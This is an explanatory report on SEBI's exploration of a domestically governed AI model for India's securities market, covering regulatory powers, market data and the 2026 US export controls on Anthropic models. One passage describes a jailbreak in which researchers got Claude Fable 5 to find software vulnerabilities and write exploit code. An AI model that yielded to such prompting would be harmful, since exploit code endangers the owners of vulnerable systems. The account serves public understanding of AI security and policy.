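# SEBI's proposal for a domestic AI model for India's securities market

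## SEBI and the market it regulates

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) is the statutory regulator of India's securities market, where investors trade shares, bonds, derivatives and fund units. On 28 October 2026, its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that SEBI was exploring an artificial intelligence (AI) model for this market that would be developed and controlled in India, according to Business Standard's *BFSI Insight Summit* (2026). No such model exists yet. Its possible uses depend largely on SEBI's legal powers and on who holds the market's data.

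### The regulator and its powers

The Indian government created SEBI by resolution in April 1988. According to SEBI, it gained statutory powers on 30 January 1992, when the provisions of *The Securities and Exchange Board of India Act, 1992* took effect. Section 11 of the Act, as published by India Code, requires SEBI to protect investors and to promote the development of the securities market and regulate it. The duty to develop the market is probably the best legal basis for a shared AI model, since a regulator that only policed the market would have little reason to sponsor software for the firms it supervises.

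SEBI's authority over those firms begins with registration. Under section 12, no broker, investment adviser, portfolio manager or other intermediary may deal in securities without a certificate from SEBI, which carries conditions. SEBI can then inspect and audit the firm. During an investigation, it can suspend trading in a security, bar a person from the market and impound the proceeds of a suspect trade. It can also freeze bank accounts for up to 90 days, but a special court must confirm the freeze within that time. Under section 11B, it can order anyone who profited from a breach to hand over the gain.

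SEBI has wide powers to obtain information. It may call for records from exchanges, mutual funds and intermediaries, and it has a civil court's power to summon people and examine them on oath. It may also demand records from any person, including a bank, if it considers them relevant to an investigation or inquiry into a securities transaction. Someone who withholds records from a SEBI investigator without reasonable cause risks up to a year in prison and a fine of up to 10 million rupees, plus up to 500,000 rupees for each further day they withhold them. A looser clause allows SEBI to call for information from agencies it specifies whenever it thinks the information necessary for its work. The sections on SEBI's functions do not settle whether this clause would cover collecting trading records to train a model.

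The Board has nine seats, eight of which were filled at the end of March 2026. The seats are for the chairman, two officials from the finance and corporate affairs ministries, one official from the Reserve Bank of India (the central bank), and five other members, at least three of them full-time. The central government appoints the chairman and the five other members, and it can end their terms with three months' notice or three months' pay. PRS Legislative Research's *The Securities Markets Code, 2025*, a brief on a bill that would replace the 1992 Act, argues that this power may undermine SEBI's independence. If SEBI controls the AI model, this power also gives the government some indirect control over it.

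The bill keeps SEBI as regulator, retains the government's power of dismissal and raises the number of seats to 15. It would also write into statute the term market infrastructure institution (MII), which covers stock exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories. A parliamentary committee reported on the bill on 23 July 2026. It observed that several provisions give SEBI broad discretion without adequate guidance, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. Governance Now's *Monsoon session of parliament adjourns sine die* (2026) does not list the bill among those passed in the session, whose sittings ended on 13 August. Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21* reported that the winter session runs from 21 to 30 December. The 1992 Act governs until Parliament passes the bill and it comes into force.

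### The size of the market and of its firms

India's listed companies were worth about 412 trillion rupees on 31 March 2026, or 118.8% of GDP, according to SEBI's *Annual Report 2025-26*. That made the market the fifth largest in the world. The ratio of market value to GDP was 130.1% a year earlier. In October 2026 Pandey put it at about 130%, up from 69% in the financial year 2015-16.

In April 2026 Pandey cited more than 140 million unique investors and over 5,900 listed companies, according to News On AIR's *SEBI Chairman Says Technology is Reshaping Trading, Distribution and Advice* (2026). The annual report gives a lower figure of 121.8 million unique demat accounts, which hold shares in electronic form. People who own mutual fund units but have no demat account may explain part of the gap. On either count, most of these investors have entered the market since 2020, when there were about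 33 million unique demat accounts.

SEBI calls the firms it supervises regulated entities, and the term covers everything from a national exchange to an adviser working alone. The annual report gives these numbers for the main types of intermediary:

| Type of firm | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock brokers | 4,744 | 4,721 |
| Research analysts | 1,577 | 1,826 |
| Investment advisers | 931 | 981 |
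| Depository participants | 850 | 887 |
| Registrars and share transfer agents | 77 | 80 |

The total of 4,721 brokers is a poor guide to how many firms trade shares. The same report lists only 1,245 brokers for shares at BSE, the former Bombay Stock Exchange, and 1,233 at the larger National Stock Exchange (NSE), and many firms belong to both.

Share brokers vary enormously in size. The 100 largest handled 91% of share turnover in 2025-26. If some 1,250 brokers trade shares, the other 1,150 split the remaining 9%, and the average firm in the top 100 does more than a hundred times the business of the average firm outside it. NSE's ten largest brokers by turnover had 51.5% of all clients in March 2026, up from 48.3% a year before. At the other end of the scale, 96 of BSE's share brokers are sole proprietorships. The register of advisers changes quickly, with 329 joining during the year and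 279 leaving.

The gap between large and small brokers is part of the case for a shared model. A broker with millions of clients can hire engineers and negotiate with AI companies, while a sole proprietor has to buy whatever is on sale or go without. But a model used only by small firms would reach most brokers and less than a tenth of the trading, and it would miss about half of the clients on NSE. To benefit investors at large, the model would have to be good enough for the big brokers to want it too.

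### One trade and the data it leaves

Suppose an investor buys 100 shares through a broker's phone app. The broker has already checked the investor's identity and bank details. Specialised agencies store the identity records so that other financial firms can reuse them, and SEBI had registered six such agencies by March 2026. When the order arrives, the broker's system checks that the investor has the money, attaches a client code and passes the order to an exchange. The broker records who ordered what, when, at what price and through which channel. It also holds the client's trading history with the firm, so its files are among the most personal in the market.

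The exchange matches the order with someone else's offer to sell. It stores every order it receives, including those that traders change or cancel, with the time, the broker and the client code. Investigators looking for manipulation start from these records. The public sees prices and quantities without names. Computers that trading firms place in the exchange's data centre accounted for 38.7% of share turnover in 2025-26, and mobile apps for 21.7%.

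A clearing corporation then guarantees that both sides will get what they agreed. It nets each clearing member's trades instead of settling them separately, so a member whose clients have bought 500 shares of a company and sold 400 only has to receive 100. Netting is one reason only 29.3% of the shares traded in 2025-26 ended in delivery; traders who buy and sell the same share within a day leave nothing to deliver. The clearing corporation's data show what each member owes and what collateral it has posted, and therefore which firms are under strain.

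Trades normally settle on the next working day. The shares go into the buyer's account at one of two depositories, NSDL or CDSL, and the money goes to the seller's bank account. In March 2026 NSDL had 44.4 million investor accounts and CDSL had 180.1 million. Investors deal with a depository through a depository participant, which is often their broker. The depository's records establish how many shares of each company an investor owns, and the banks keep the record of the money.

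The data on a single purchase ends up in at least five places. The broker sees only its own clients, the exchange sees all orders on its own platform but not those on its rival's, and the depository sees holdings but not the orders that led to them. SEBI can require all of this data. In the annual report, Pandey describes data as a second layer of market infrastructure, now as critical as the exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories. Much of the data is also sensitive. For example, a rival that saw a fund's unfinished orders would know what the fund was about to buy.

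### The AI terms

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. It computes each prediction from its parameters, often many billions of numbers. To train the model, a computer runs it over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the fragment that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers can then create a specialised model by continuing the training on narrower material, such as company filings or SEBI's circulars.

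A model cannot look up a rule in its parameters as it could in a database, so it may produce a fluent but false sentence, such as one citing a SEBI circular that does not exist. This is usually called hallucination. Developers can reduce it by having the program search real documents before it answers, but a compliance officer still has to check the result.

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Most users access them as hosted models, which run on a provider's computers. A broker that uses a hosted model to summarise a client's trades has to send those trades to the provider, and the broker's tool stops working if the provider or its government cuts off access. Open-weight models avoid both problems because their developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights"). Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model in-house, without sending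 client data to a provider. However, the user has to buy or rent that hardware and keep the system secure, which is hard for a small firm.

"Domestic" can refer to where the computers are, who trained the model, or who has the right to change it and switch it off. An Indian institution could run a foreign open-weight model on servers in Mumbai and keep all the data in the country without training anything itself.

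### Digital public infrastructure

Pandey described the model as a possible form of digital public infrastructure (DPI). DPI is a shared digital system, run under public rules, on which many firms build their own services. The usual Indian example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which began in 2016 and moves money between bank accounts within seconds.

Participants in UPI share only a format for payment instructions, a form of address for accounts, and a central switch that routes each instruction from one bank to another. The National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company owned by banks, runs the switch, and the Reserve Bank oversees it. The banks keep the accounts and move the money. Companies such as PhonePe and Google Pay build the apps and compete for users. A customer of one bank can therefore use any of these apps to pay a shop that banks elsewhere, and a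 new app maker needs a partner bank but not its own payment network.

SEBI already builds on UPI, a payment system it does not run. Since October 2025, brokers and other intermediaries registered with SEBI have been able to collect money through "validated" UPI addresses reserved for them. Investors can look up an address in a tool called SEBI Check before sending money, to avoid paying an impostor.

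UPI is only a loose comparison for a shared AI model. Both sides of a UPI payment can see whether it arrived, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, and the user may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The operator of a shared model would have to test it continually and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Running a payment switch involves no closely comparable work.

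Cost is another difference. UPI is free for consumers. When Parliament passed a tax bill with a provision on electronic payments in August 2026, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, promised that consumers and small merchants would not pay a fee on UPI transactions, according to ANI's *Parliament Clears Taxation Bill; No UPI MDR for Small Traders* (2026). The government had not yet decided whether larger merchants would. Routing a payment message costs very little, but each answer from a large language model takes far more computing, so someone would have to fund a free service for thousands of brokers and advisers from the start.

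## What SEBI has said about the model

Almost everything public about the model comes from remarks Pandey made on 28 October and 20 November 2026. SEBI does not appear to have published anything about it. SEBI (2025) posted the chairman's address from the 2025 edition of the October event on its website, but no official text of the 2026 address seems to be available, and Pandey made some of the November remarks to reporters. The wording of his remarks therefore comes from press reports, which differ on what the model is for.

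### Before the announcement

SEBI was already using AI for its own work. In the annual report, SEBI's chairman, Pandey, described a move to "AI-driven oversight" and supervisory technology (suptech), which is software a regulator uses to supervise firms and markets. In September 2026 he gave a keynote on predictive supervision through suptech and AI at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai. TaxGuru's *SEBI Chairman Addresses Global Fintech Fest 2026* does not list a domestic model among the main points.

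In May, Pandey told a conference in Mumbai that frontier models such as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, could find weaknesses faster and also exploit them "at speed and scale", according to Telecomlive's *Sebi flags AI risks, plans advisory on cyber resilience and market safeguards*. Pandey was then concerned about what an attacker might do with such a model, and by October also about whether the models would be available at all.

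### The statement of 28 October

Pandey announced the idea in a keynote at the BFSI Insight Summit, a conference on banking, financial services and insurance that the newspaper Business Standard holds in Mumbai. Business Standard reported that he cited concerns about the confidentiality and availability of frontier models and said SEBI was looking into an AI model for the securities market that "could be built and governed domestically" and would be a kind of DPI. A Reuters story, published by VCCircle as *SEBI weighs domestic AI model for securities trading, says Chairman Tuhin Pandey* (2026), paraphrases the proposal in nearly the same words, so the quotation is probably accurate. Reuters did not mention the two concerns.

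SEBI had not firmly committed to building the model. It was exploring the possibility, and the model "could" take this form. Some headlines suggested a firmer commitment. The one in Business Standard's Hindi edition translates as "SEBI preparing to build a homegrown AI model for the share market", though the summary below it says only that SEBI is exploring the possibility.

A shared model might address only one of Pandey's two concerns, unlike an open-weight model that each broker runs in-house. Hosting the model centrally in India would secure its availability, which had become a practical concern after the access restrictions of 2026, but brokers would still send client data to an outside body. If that body were an exchange or SEBI itself, some brokers might trust it less than they trust a foreign software company.

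Speaking about AI in general in the same speech, Pandey said it could improve services, risk assessment and supervision, and identify patterns that deserve a closer look. Pandey set three conditions: reliable data, effective oversight of models, and clarity about who is responsible for decisions, according to Business Standard's *Sebi exploring India-specific AI model for securities market oversight* (2026). The last condition is harder to meet with a shared model than with a firm's own, because the developer, the host and the firm could each blame the others for a bad answer.

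The model was a small part of the speech. Pandey also covered the rules for foreign investors and for listings by smaller companies, SEBI's work on the IOSCO toolkit for supervising AI, several cybersecurity measures, and a technology roadmap for MIIs with short-term and long-term goals. Press accounts of the speech do not connect the model to the roadmap, though a shared model would fit naturally there.

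### The statement of 20 November

Just over three weeks later, Pandey told the CII DFS Financing Summit (CII is the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association) that a committee was examining the risks and opportunities of AI, and whether a domestic model was feasible as a DPI project. Business Standard's *Sebi studies domestic AI model to make regulatory tools cheaper, safer* (2026) reports that the committee was in the "initial stages" and was asking market participants whether they could develop the model jointly. The aim was to make AI-based regulatory tools "secure, affordable and accessible, particularly for smaller regulated ...".

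In October Pandey gave reasons that apply to any user of a foreign hosted model, including the largest broker and SEBI itself. In November cost appeared as a new concern, and the emphasis moved to firms that cannot afford good tools. "Secure" may still cover confidentiality. "Accessible" could mean that nobody abroad can cut the model off, but next to "smaller regulated entities" it more likely means that small firms can obtain and use it.

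The description of the model also changed slightly, from "built and governed" in India in October to only "domestically-governed" in the sentence quoted in November. If Pandey chose the shorter phrase deliberately, the plan could allow an Indian institution to adapt a foreign open-weight model and control the result, a much smaller project than training a model from scratch. But the wording is weak evidence of a change in plan, since Business Standard had already used "domestically governed" as shorthand in its first story on the October speech.

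Reporters also described the link with DPI in different ways. In October they described the model itself as a form of DPI, which suggests a shared service that many firms can build on, as payment apps build on UPI. In November Business Standard wrote that the committee was looking at development "through" DPI, which could also mean using existing public systems to build the model. Rana, in *SEBI Explores Its Own AI Model, Plans Framework to Boost Bond Trading*, called it SEBI's "own" model and part of India's DPI. "Own" suggests that SEBI would be in charge, which is slightly at odds with joint development.

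Pandey did not explain what joint development would involve. Market participants could contribute money, engineers, data or people to check the model's answers. The exchanges and big brokers have the most to contribute, but Pandey wants to help small firms, so a big broker would need some reason to take part, even if only pressure from its regulator. Data may be the hardest contribution to get, because a shared model trained on a broker's records could reveal useful information to its competitors.

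Pandey raised hallucination as a risk both on stage and to the press at the event. The committee is to consider what guardrails the model needs, and Rana reported that Pandey wanted safeguards in place before anyone adopts the technology. The committee could presumably also conclude that SEBI should not go ahead. As of early December 2026, the November remarks appear to be the latest public statement on the model.

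### Three readings of the purpose

Business Standard's first headline in October said the model was for market "oversight", while the headline on VCCircle's copy of the Reuters story said "securities trading". In November, Business Standard's headline said the model was meant to make "regulatory tools" cheaper and safer. Trading is the least plausible of these purposes. Nothing in Pandey's quoted words suggests a model that picks shares or places orders, and the Reuters story doesn't mention one. A regulator that sponsored such a model would also be influencing prices in the market it regulates.

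The remaining descriptions allow three readings.

On the first reading, the model is a tool for SEBI's own supervisors. An official might use it to compare a company's announcements with a trading alert and draft questions for the broker involved. The word "oversight" supports this reading, as do Pandey's remarks about supervision and spotting patterns. In November, Business Standard also described the model as part of SEBI's push for "smarter regulation", alongside the AI tools SEBI already uses to check advertisements and compliance reports. Confidentiality would be a strong reason to build such a tool, because SEBI could hardly send its order records and investigation files to a foreign provider. However, the headline and the reference to smarter regulation are the newspaper's words, and Pandey's remarks about supervision concerned AI in general. SEBI could also build an internal tool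 without calling it DPI or asking brokers to help.

On the second reading, the model is a compliance tool for firms. An investment adviser working alone could ask it which disclosures a new client must receive, or have it check a draft advertisement against SEBI's rules. Pandey's November sentence is the best evidence for this reading. "Regulatory tools" could mean tools that a regulator uses or tools for following its rules, but a small broker supervises nobody, so the tools it uses must mostly be for following rules. The reading also fits SEBI's other plans for brokers. Four days before the October speech, Pandey said that SEBI was working on a graded compliance framework for them and a sandbox for AI applications, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). If "graded" means lighter duties for smaller brokers, the framework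 would reduce their compliance work, and an affordable AI tool would help with the rest.

In August Pandey said that every regulated entity is fully responsible for any AI tool it uses, whether it developed the tool or obtained it from a third party, Outlook Money reported. By that standard, if SEBI's model, used as a compliance tool, wrongly told an adviser that a disclosure was unnecessary, the adviser would be at fault, even though SEBI had sponsored the model. Pandey was speaking before the proposal became public, and SEBI has not said whether it would treat its own model differently. If the same standard applies, a cautious adviser would have to check every answer against the original rule, which would take away part of the saving.

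On the third reading, it is a base model, meaning a general model of the securities market on which SEBI and firms each build their own tools. SEBI might add a tool for reviewing filings, and a software company might add one that answers small brokers' questions. Nobody has used the term "base model" in public, but Pandey spoke in October of a model for the securities market as a whole, in the form of DPI, and in November of a model that would make tools affordable. In both cases, people would use tools built on the model. Joint development makes more sense here too, since every participant could build on the model.

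The third reading fits Pandey's words best, because it covers both the supervision he discussed in October and the small firms he mentioned in November. It is also the hardest to carry out. A broker would not ask the model about a possible breach if SEBI could read the question. SEBI would not want a trader to get the model to reveal which patterns set off an alert, which could happen if developers had trained it on enforcement files. The operator would have to keep SEBI's data and questions separate from those of market participants, perhaps by running separate copies and training the market participants' copy only on public documents. SEBI may not yet have chosen among the three, and the outlets may disagree for that reason.

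### What SEBI has not disclosed

SEBI has released almost no details that would allow an outsider to judge the project's cost or feasibility. The table lists what Pandey has said on each point and what is still open.

| Matter | On record | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | "Built and governed domestically" in October, "domestically-governed" in November | Whether developers would train a new model or adapt an open-weight one |
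| Size | Nothing | The number of parameters, and so the hardware needed |
| Builder | The committee is asking about joint development | Who would lead, and whether AI companies would take part |
| Budget | Tools should be affordable for smaller firms | The total cost, who would pay it, and any fee for users |
| Training data | The model would be specific to the securities market | Whether the data would include trading or client records |
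| Host | Nothing beyond domestic governance | Who would run the computers and who could read users' questions |
| Legal basis | Nothing | Which of SEBI's powers would apply, and whether SEBI would need new rules |
| Timetable | "Initial stages" | Dates for the committee's findings, a trial or a launch |
| Committee | It exists and is consulting market participants | Its members, its terms of reference and whether it will publish a report |

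Much else about the project would depend on the base model and training data. A small team could adapt an existing open-weight model to SEBI's circulars and company filings, and the legal questions would be fairly modest because those documents are public. Training on client or order records would be legally harder because it is unclear whether SEBI has the power to collect them for that purpose. It would also affect who could host the model, since firms and investors would want to know who holds the records.

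### Reactions

No broker, exchange, AI company or commentator appears to have published a response to the model. One likely reason is that SEBI has not asked for any. It has issued a consultation paper on share offerings by smaller companies and plans one on the rules for foreign investors, but has announced none on the model. Firms that have spoken to the committee may have given their views privately.

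The closest public criticism concerns the guidelines on firms' use of AI, which Pandey promised in mid-November, according to Prokerala's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026). On 21 November, the day after Pandey's second statement on the model, Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reported experts' warnings that faulty algorithms, biased recommendations and weak human oversight could cost retail investors money. These warnings were about automated investment advice, so they apply to the model only if firms use it to build advisory tools. The concern would then be greater, because an error in a model shared by hundreds of advisers could reach all their clients at about the same time.

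## The 2026 restrictions on frontier AI models

In October Pandey cited concerns about the availability and confidentiality of frontier models as reasons for a domestic model. The concern about availability stemmed from events in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from two of the world's most capable models and Indian users lost access to the public one for almost three weeks. By the time Pandey spoke, however, that model had been available again for nearly four months, and Indian firms could run models from the same developer on servers in India.

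### The gated release of Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company considered the model's cyber capabilities too dangerous for a public release, according to *The Making of a Mythos* from IDSA, an Indian defence research institute. The organisations joined a programme called Project Glasswing and used the model to search their own code for weaknesses. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

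By 17 April, the Indian payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked Anthropic for early access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). ThePrint reported that Infosys, which makes the widely used Finacle banking software, had to use one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models instead to look for flaws.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including India. It did not name the Indian organisations. Officials said there were fewer than ten, some in banking and finance, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026).

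Reports conflict on whether Indian government agencies were among them. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June that they had secured access. But IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported that S. Krishnan, the top official at the IT ministry, said on 13 July that India was still negotiating. Ministry sources confirmed only in early November that the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had the model. The June reports probably described an offer, since each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gained access.

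### The June export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*. It switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order arrived before dawn on Saturday in Mumbai, so a broker that had built Fable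 5 into its software would have had the weekend to find a replacement before trading resumed.

Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details and that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in the letter the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The two accounts are compatible, because a jailbreak would make the public model more useful to a foreign intelligence service.

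Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had shut out every user because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tests on weaker models, including some from other companies, those models found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew a model over an ability that was already widely available.

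The legal basis could affect Indian users of other models too. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. It also treated remote access to the model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software from abroad was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

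If remote use counts as an export, the US government can cut off an Indian firm's access to a hosted model by writing to the company that runs it. It can decide quickly and does not have to publish a rule first. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to.

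### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model first to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. There were more than 100 of these organisations, according to Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026). The exemption did not help Indian users of Fable 5. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the US government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The US government was therefore starting to decide who got early access to new models from more than one company.

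The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds regained access soon afterwards. Indian users needed no separate permission. Anthropic had added a filter to the restored model that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

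Mythos 5 took longer to reach users outside the United States. On 30 June Anthropic was still talking with the US government about access for its international partners. The department reserved the right to bring back licensing if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

### What Indian institutions lost

The June suspension seems to have disrupted Indian finance very little. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, hardly long enough for a bank to test it, let alone depend on it. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8. No Indian bank, exchange or depository appears to have reported an interruption. The firms most at risk were probably those whose software automatically moves to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* singled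 out this case in its advice to businesses.

The political effect was larger. Within days the Indian government had started work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure and asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to identify gaps in the country's AI strategy, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt to double down on indigenous AI infra development*. Krishnan also raised the matter in Washington, and on 25 June he said American officials had assured India that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. Fable 5 was still unavailable that day. The assurance also does not address models India has never had, and it is hard to reconcile with the right the Commerce Department reserved five days later.

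India never had general access to Mythos, and it lost its access to Fable 5. A domestic model would help with the loss of Fable 5 if it did the work well enough. It would be little help with the lack of Mythos, because a model for the securities market would not find software flaws the way Mythos does. In the meantime, CERT-In tested code with substitute models, which Krishnan estimated offered 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities.

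In June, a firm could have switched to an older model for most of the uses Pandey seems to have in mind, such as answering a compliance question. A contract with a second supplier would have given further protection. The availability argument for a domestic model therefore depends on a wider restriction than any so far, covering all of one company's models or all American ones. Such a restriction is possible under the Commerce Department's reading of export law, but it is less likely because it would do far more economic damage on both sides.

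### The Reserve Bank's advisories

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which regulates banks and payment companies, had begun to prepare for these problems before the shutdown. It sent an advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats to commercial banks on 27 April and one to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. KPMG's summary, *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), divides the contents into two parts. In the first, the RBI tells banks how to defend themselves against attackers who use AI. They should repair critical flaws faster, keep an up-to-date inventory of their systems, and plan as if an intruder will get in. Their staff may use AI tools for cybersecurity and IT work only under approved arrangements, with controls to stop data leaking through external or public tools.

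The second part covers banks' use of AI more generally and relates closely to Pandey's two concerns. A bank must have a fallback in case an AI system fails, and a way for staff to override it. It must also assess the risks of any AI service it buys from outside. KPMG lists limited audit rights and weak exit arrangements among those risks. The bank must log its AI systems' inputs and outputs, and protect sensitive data in those systems with measures such as encryption and access controls.

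In June the RBI also asked banks and other firms it regulates to assess their gaps and agree a plan, with board approval, by the end of the month, according to *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026). A partner at the consultancy EY India told Kawale and Panda that firms under SEBI had to carry out a similar assessment. Early that month, the RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said the RBI was prepared for the threat but was still waiting to learn which Indian institutions would receive Mythos.

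The location of data was a separate concern. According to The Star's *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026), unnamed sources told Reuters in April that the RBI would require any AI analysis of Indian customers' data to comply with its 2018 localisation rule. That rule requires payment companies to store transaction data only in India. Because it is about payments, it would not by itself stop a broker from sending a client's trading history abroad.

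### What an official reveals to a hosted model

Suppose SEBI suspects a dealer at a mutual fund of telling friends about the fund's large orders before placing them. The unpublished investigation file contains order records, bank statements, an informant's statement and a draft order to freeze accounts. An official asks a hosted frontier model to build a timeline and write questions for the dealer.

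A prompt alone can reveal whom SEBI is investigating and for what, for example if it asks whether a named person traded ahead of a named fund. A suspect who learned of the prompt could move the money before SEBI froze the accounts. An outsider who learned of it could sell shares in the company that manages the fund before the news came out.

If an official attaches a file, the whole file goes to the model's provider. Some tools first search an archive and send only the passages that look relevant, but a careless search can also pull in pages from other cases. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the provider's computers ordinarily have to decrypt it before the model can process it.

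The provider may then screen the request. Anthropic runs smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that look for dangerous uses. When they block a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8. An official investigating a hacked trading account might well trigger the classifiers by including the hacker's code, and a second model would then process the same evidence.

A provider might also keep its copy of a conversation after an official deletes the chat. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. SEBI would presumably keep logs too, as the RBI expects banks to, and those logs would need as much protection as the file.

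Finally, the provider has to obey the law of its home country. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities with a warrant or other legal process to require communications and cloud companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. The Act probably covers a company that hosts an AI model. Anthropic has also committed to notifying the US government of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, which concerns attackers more than customers' ordinary work. There is no public evidence that an American agency has obtained an Indian regulator's queries by either route, but an American court could decide who sees part of an Indian investigation, possibly without SEBI's knowledge.

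Much of this also applies to foreign email and cloud storage, which many institutions accept. With a chatbot, staff may also be tempted to paste in whatever document is at hand before anyone has decided whether it may be shared outside the institution. In January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office computers and devices because of the risk to confidential government documents. The instruction was for the ministry's own staff, and SEBI is a separate statutory body.

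India does not seem to have a general ban on officials using hosted AI. Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Security Fears* suggests a stricter policy for banks, but no other outlet appears to have confirmed it, and it is hard to reconcile with the reports that Indian banking organisations had received the model.

CERT-In's use of Mythos is a better guide to official practice. The agency started with limited datasets in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Ministry sources said that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". SEBI could take the same approach by keeping investigation files off hosted models and using those models freely on published circulars.

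### Contracts, local hosting and open-weight models

SEBI and the firms it regulates can already reduce both risks without a new model. The main options differ in who can read the queries and who can stop the service.

| Supply route | Who could read the queries | Who could cut off access | Main dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted model with a business contract | The provider, and its home government through legal process | The provider or its home government | The provider |
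| Foreign hosted model on servers in India | Much the same, though processing stays in India | The provider or its home government | The provider and its cloud company |
| Foreign open-weight model on the user's own servers | The user's own staff | No one outside, for a copy already downloaded | Imported chips, and the developer for new versions |
| Model trained and hosted in India for many firms | The Indian operator, and Indian authorities through legal process | The operator or the Indian government | Imported chips and the operator |

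A contract mainly helps with confidentiality. A provider can promise not to train on a customer's data, to delete it quickly, to allow audits and to give notice of legal demands where the law permits. But it cannot promise to defy an order from its government, and the June order cut off paying customers too. Providers can also tighten their terms for the newest models, as Anthropic did with its 30-day retention rule. An adviser working alone cannot negotiate any of this, but SEBI might be able to negotiate standard terms for thousands of small firms, which would probably be cheaper and faster than building a model for them.

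The government was already pressing in May for Anthropic's models to be hosted in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. In August, Anthropic announced that its Claude models would soon run in India through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, so that prompts and answers would stay in the country. *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reported that Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank and the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, were already using Claude. The models were running in India through Bedrock by 5 October, according to Business Today's *Anthropic Claude models get local inference in India via Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

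Local hosting makes it easier to comply with rules on where data is processed, but the model remains under American control. Anthropic rents the capacity from Amazon, another American company, so the CLOUD Act would probably still apply. The June order would also have applied, since it covered foreign nationals everywhere and even transfers within a foreign country. Manoj Dhanda, the head of the Indian cloud company Utho, said in Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.'s Call for Sovereign AI* that "owning your data is not the same as owning your capability." Dhanda sells a domestic alternative, but the June order supports his point.

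Running an open-weight model on its own servers gives SEBI the most control over its data and its access to the model, because investigation files stay on its premises and no foreign government can withdraw a downloaded copy. Open-weight models are generally less capable than frontier models, but the difference may not matter for tasks such as compiling a timeline of trades.

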